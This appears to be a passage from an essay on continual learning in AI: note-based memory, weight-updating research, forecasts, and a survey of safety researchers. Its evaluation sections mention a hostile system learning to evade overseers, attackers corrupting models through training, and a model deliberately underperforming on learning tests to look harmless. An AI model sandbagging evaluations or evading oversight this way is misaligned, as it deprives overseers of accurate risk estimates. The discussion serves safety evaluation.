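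Low scores on such tests are only partly reassuring. In the illustrative model of repeated attempts, even slow learning made a hostile system much more likely to succeed when overseers missed most of its failures. A single agent's score is also a poor guide to what more than a thousand agents can learn from a shared message board.

### What companies have released

Developers have so far given their products memory mainly by saving text. Samuel Knoche's 2026 essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the main methods. Claude and ChatGPT summarise a user's conversations in a profile, which the software loads at the start of each new chat. Coding agents have notes files and can also open "skills", folders of guidance for particular kinds of work. When a session outgrows the context window, the software condenses hours of work into a few thousand tokens. Researchers have also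 trained agents to condense their own work by splitting off a subtask and keeping only a summary of the result.

None of this changes the model's weights. Users who tested ChatGPT's memory in 2025 found that it recalled a detail from an earlier chat either clearly or not at all. That suggests it was looking up text, since training on the chats would probably have left vaguer memories.

Cursor's frequent retraining of Composer comes closer to learning through the weights, but doing this separately for each customer is harder. In September 2026, the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel discussed the problem with John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, who all work at AI companies, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张's Chinese account of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill thinks a model trained on examples starts to lose its general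 abilities after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves those abilities better but also adds little new knowledge.

Millidge added that a model eventually stops improving with further training, which is why companies still train new ones from scratch. All three expected the interval between new versions to shrink from months to weeks, then days and perhaps hours. They thought continual learning would then be solved. If they are right, the line of models will gradually learn faster, and no single release will mark the end of fixed weights.

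Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks forgetting is much easier to overcome. He and Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind one of their training methods. A cure would be an important advance, but a system must also learn useful things efficiently from messy experience.

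### Weights that change during use

Knoche thinks that learning through the weights may be closer than most people assume. Models already store an enormous amount of knowledge in their weights and have an excellent short-term memory in their context windows. They lack a way to move information from their context windows into their weights, and two lines of research at Google suggest how to provide one.

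Titans, which Google researchers described at the end of 2024, adds a small memory network whose weights change as the model reads. The network learns to produce a stored value *v* when it receives a matching cue *k*. If *M* is the network and *W* stands for its weights, a simplified version of each update is

*W* ← (1 − *α*)*W* − *η*∇‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖².

The last term moves the weights towards recalling *v* correctly, and it is larger when the input is more surprising. The number *η* sets how fast the network learns, and *α* sets how fast it forgets. The full method also carries over some momentum from earlier updates. After further training on this task, Titans could combine facts scattered through a million tokens of text with more than 90% accuracy.

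The same researchers later developed Hope, a network whose parts change at different speeds. The faster parts absorb new information, while the slower ones retain lasting knowledge. They tested the idea by teaching a model two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. A model that relied on its context alone lost much of the first language when it learned the second. A model with three speeds of memory did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language.

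These results are promising, but the models were small. The largest version of Titans had 760 million weights and the largest full version of Hope had 1.3 billion, although the researchers also added Hope's memory system to an existing model with 8 billion. The methods may not work as well in models many times larger. If a company discards the updates when a session ends, the method is just a more efficient kind of context.

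Giving each user a separate set of weights would be expensive, because companies keep costs down by running many users' requests through the same weights at once. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it produces more than 2,400 streams of text at a time. A private set of weights serving one person might run at less than a hundredth of that efficiency.

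Large organisations could afford their own weights, and a developer could spread the cost by giving every customer the same update. The first widely used systems that learn by updating their weights may therefore share what they learn across a whole company or customer base. This would be bad for safety, because one bad lesson would reach many instances.

### Whether notes could be enough

Some people think developers will not need to change the weights. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued on the blog Interconnects in 2025 that companies only need to keep scaling up their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. He expected most of the improvement to come from better reasoning and more context. In February 2026, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz also predicted that skills and context would be more than good enough, and that this would be clear within the year.

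Patel's August predictions include a thought experiment against this view. A student who has never played the saxophone tries it once, writes down what she learned, and leaves. The next student, also a beginner, reads the notes, tries once, and adds to them. Patel argues that no matter how many students do this, the notes would never let the next one play well on the first try, because at some point the experience has to enter a brain. He thinks the same is true of many skills that companies will want AI to learn.

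The saxophone example is persuasive because playing an instrument is a physical skill, which is hard to convey in words. Much office work depends instead on facts and preferences that people can write down, such as which database a test needs. An AI model also has a far better grasp of most subjects than a beginner has of the saxophone. Byrnes's doubts about notes concern a more ambitious task, building whole new fields of knowledge. Notes could be enough for most jobs while open-ended discovery still requires new weights.

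Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argues on commercial grounds that AI able to do the full range of human work will probably have memory, whatever its design. His argument applies to either kind of memory. Almost every job has quirks that a worker learns by doing it, so a person who couldn't form new memories would be hard to employ, however clever. An agent without memory also has to spend time and computing power re-solving problems it has already solved.

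This is a strong reason not to count on a highly capable system forgetting everything between sessions. It gives less reason to expect the weights to change, because a notes file may capture enough of the commercial value, as Subramani and colleagues hope. If companies first build their software around plain-text memories, they will have a reason to keep using them, since engineers can read the text to find out what went wrong. A method that changes the weights would then have to be considerably better to replace them.

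### Patel's change of mind

Patel was for some time the best-known advocate of the view that weak learning would delay powerful AI. Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he rejected the idea that large companies were slow to use AI because their managers resisted change. He had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast and found it hard to get humanlike work out of them. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that weak learning was a major bottleneck. Amodei thought the problem might prove easier than it looked.

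Other forecasts from that period varied widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds of reaching the same milestone by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up its own development. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, thought it would take about a decade to fix continual learning and several other shortcomings. Ryan Greenblatt did not think AI models lacked any essential ability. In his view, they judge their own work less reliably than people do and need more examples to learn from, but they are improving in both respects.

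In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 13, 2026), Patel wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His reasons included the speed of AI's progress in mathematics and evidence that AI was already accelerating AI research. He cited METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of its use of AI.

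In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published 11 days later, Patel still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He notes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot do the job of his video editor. He expects AI to become very good at AI research while it is still poor at most jobs, and he expects this research to produce systems as generally capable as people. On this view, AI that cannot learn on the job could still help invent the systems that replace it.

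This would happen only if AI research resembles mathematics in the right way. In the same discussion, Cindy Wu objects that the hard part is turning vague aims into measures that a model can't game. Patel replies that researchers already have good measures, and suggests others, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. Asawa and colleagues' benchmark shows that learning ability can be measured. But finding out whether a system keeps improving over six months of real work may take a long time, so researchers would have to trust some quicker test. O'Neill raised a deeper doubt in September, that further progress may require a new kind of architecture that existing AI cannot invent.

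AI companies would have strong reasons to use continual learning as soon as it worked. Patel predicts that they would release their best models sooner, because each month they waited, they would miss experience that a competitor was collecting. They might charge less to customers who let the model learn from their work, and withhold their best models from those who did not. Customers would find it hard to change supplier, because they would lose a model that had learned their business. The limit could therefore disappear from leading products quite quickly once one company had overcome it.

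### A survey of safety researchers

The 2026 essay series by Subramani and colleagues reports survey answers from nine AI safety researchers, including staff at METR and Redwood Research, graduate students, and four people who asked to remain anonymous. Respondents could skip questions, and the organisers call the survey fairly low-effort, so it is better evidence of how much researchers disagree than of what most of them think.

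Five of the seven who answered thought agents with continual learning had less than a 50% chance of being widespread within three years. But four of six thought the first transformative AI would more likely than not be such an agent. (The survey defined transformative AI as AI that could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.) These views are compatible if transformative AI is more than three years away, or if it first appears inside one company. If the four are right, a weakness in learning that makes today's models safer will probably be gone by the time AI is powerful enough for that safety to matter most.

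Answers to each of the three forecasting questions spanned 70 percentage points. Some of this disagreement was about definitions. One respondent put the chance of widespread use at 40%, but would have said about 65% for working prototypes held back by problems such as cost or security. Another expected to wait 10 to 15 years. A third suggested that AI companies might already be much closer than outsiders think, because agents working inside them share so much through code and skill files.

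They also disagreed about how learning would affect an agent's goals. Eight of nine expected that continually learning agents would reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to change the goals of early transformative systems significantly. Everyone thought that continual learning would give attackers more opportunities to corrupt a model through training.

### Relying on the limit

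A developer who wants to cite weak learning as a reason to rate a model's risk lower would need to measure how much the complete product, including its notes and anything it shares with other agents, improves with experience. Running the system with and without its memory, as Asawa and colleagues did, would be a good starting point. The developer would also need tests that resemble getting past security, because a system that learns little about sales forecasts might learn a great deal about a company's defences.

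Such a result would need frequent updates. A better notes system can make a product learn faster without any change to the model, and an agent with access to its own weights might retrain itself. Patel suggests that governments should inspect AI companies every month or quarter instead of focusing on the period just before release. Developers could measure learning on the same schedule.

Learning is hardest to measure in a model that deliberately underperforms to look harmless. It could do poorly on a test of learning by ignoring its notes, just as it could hide other abilities. Evaluators could look for signs of this, such as a model using its notes well in everyday work but badly in tests. They could also train the model to do as well as possible on the test, which might bring out a hidden ability. If its gain stayed low after this training, the developer would have better grounds for thinking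 the weakness was real, at least until the next version.
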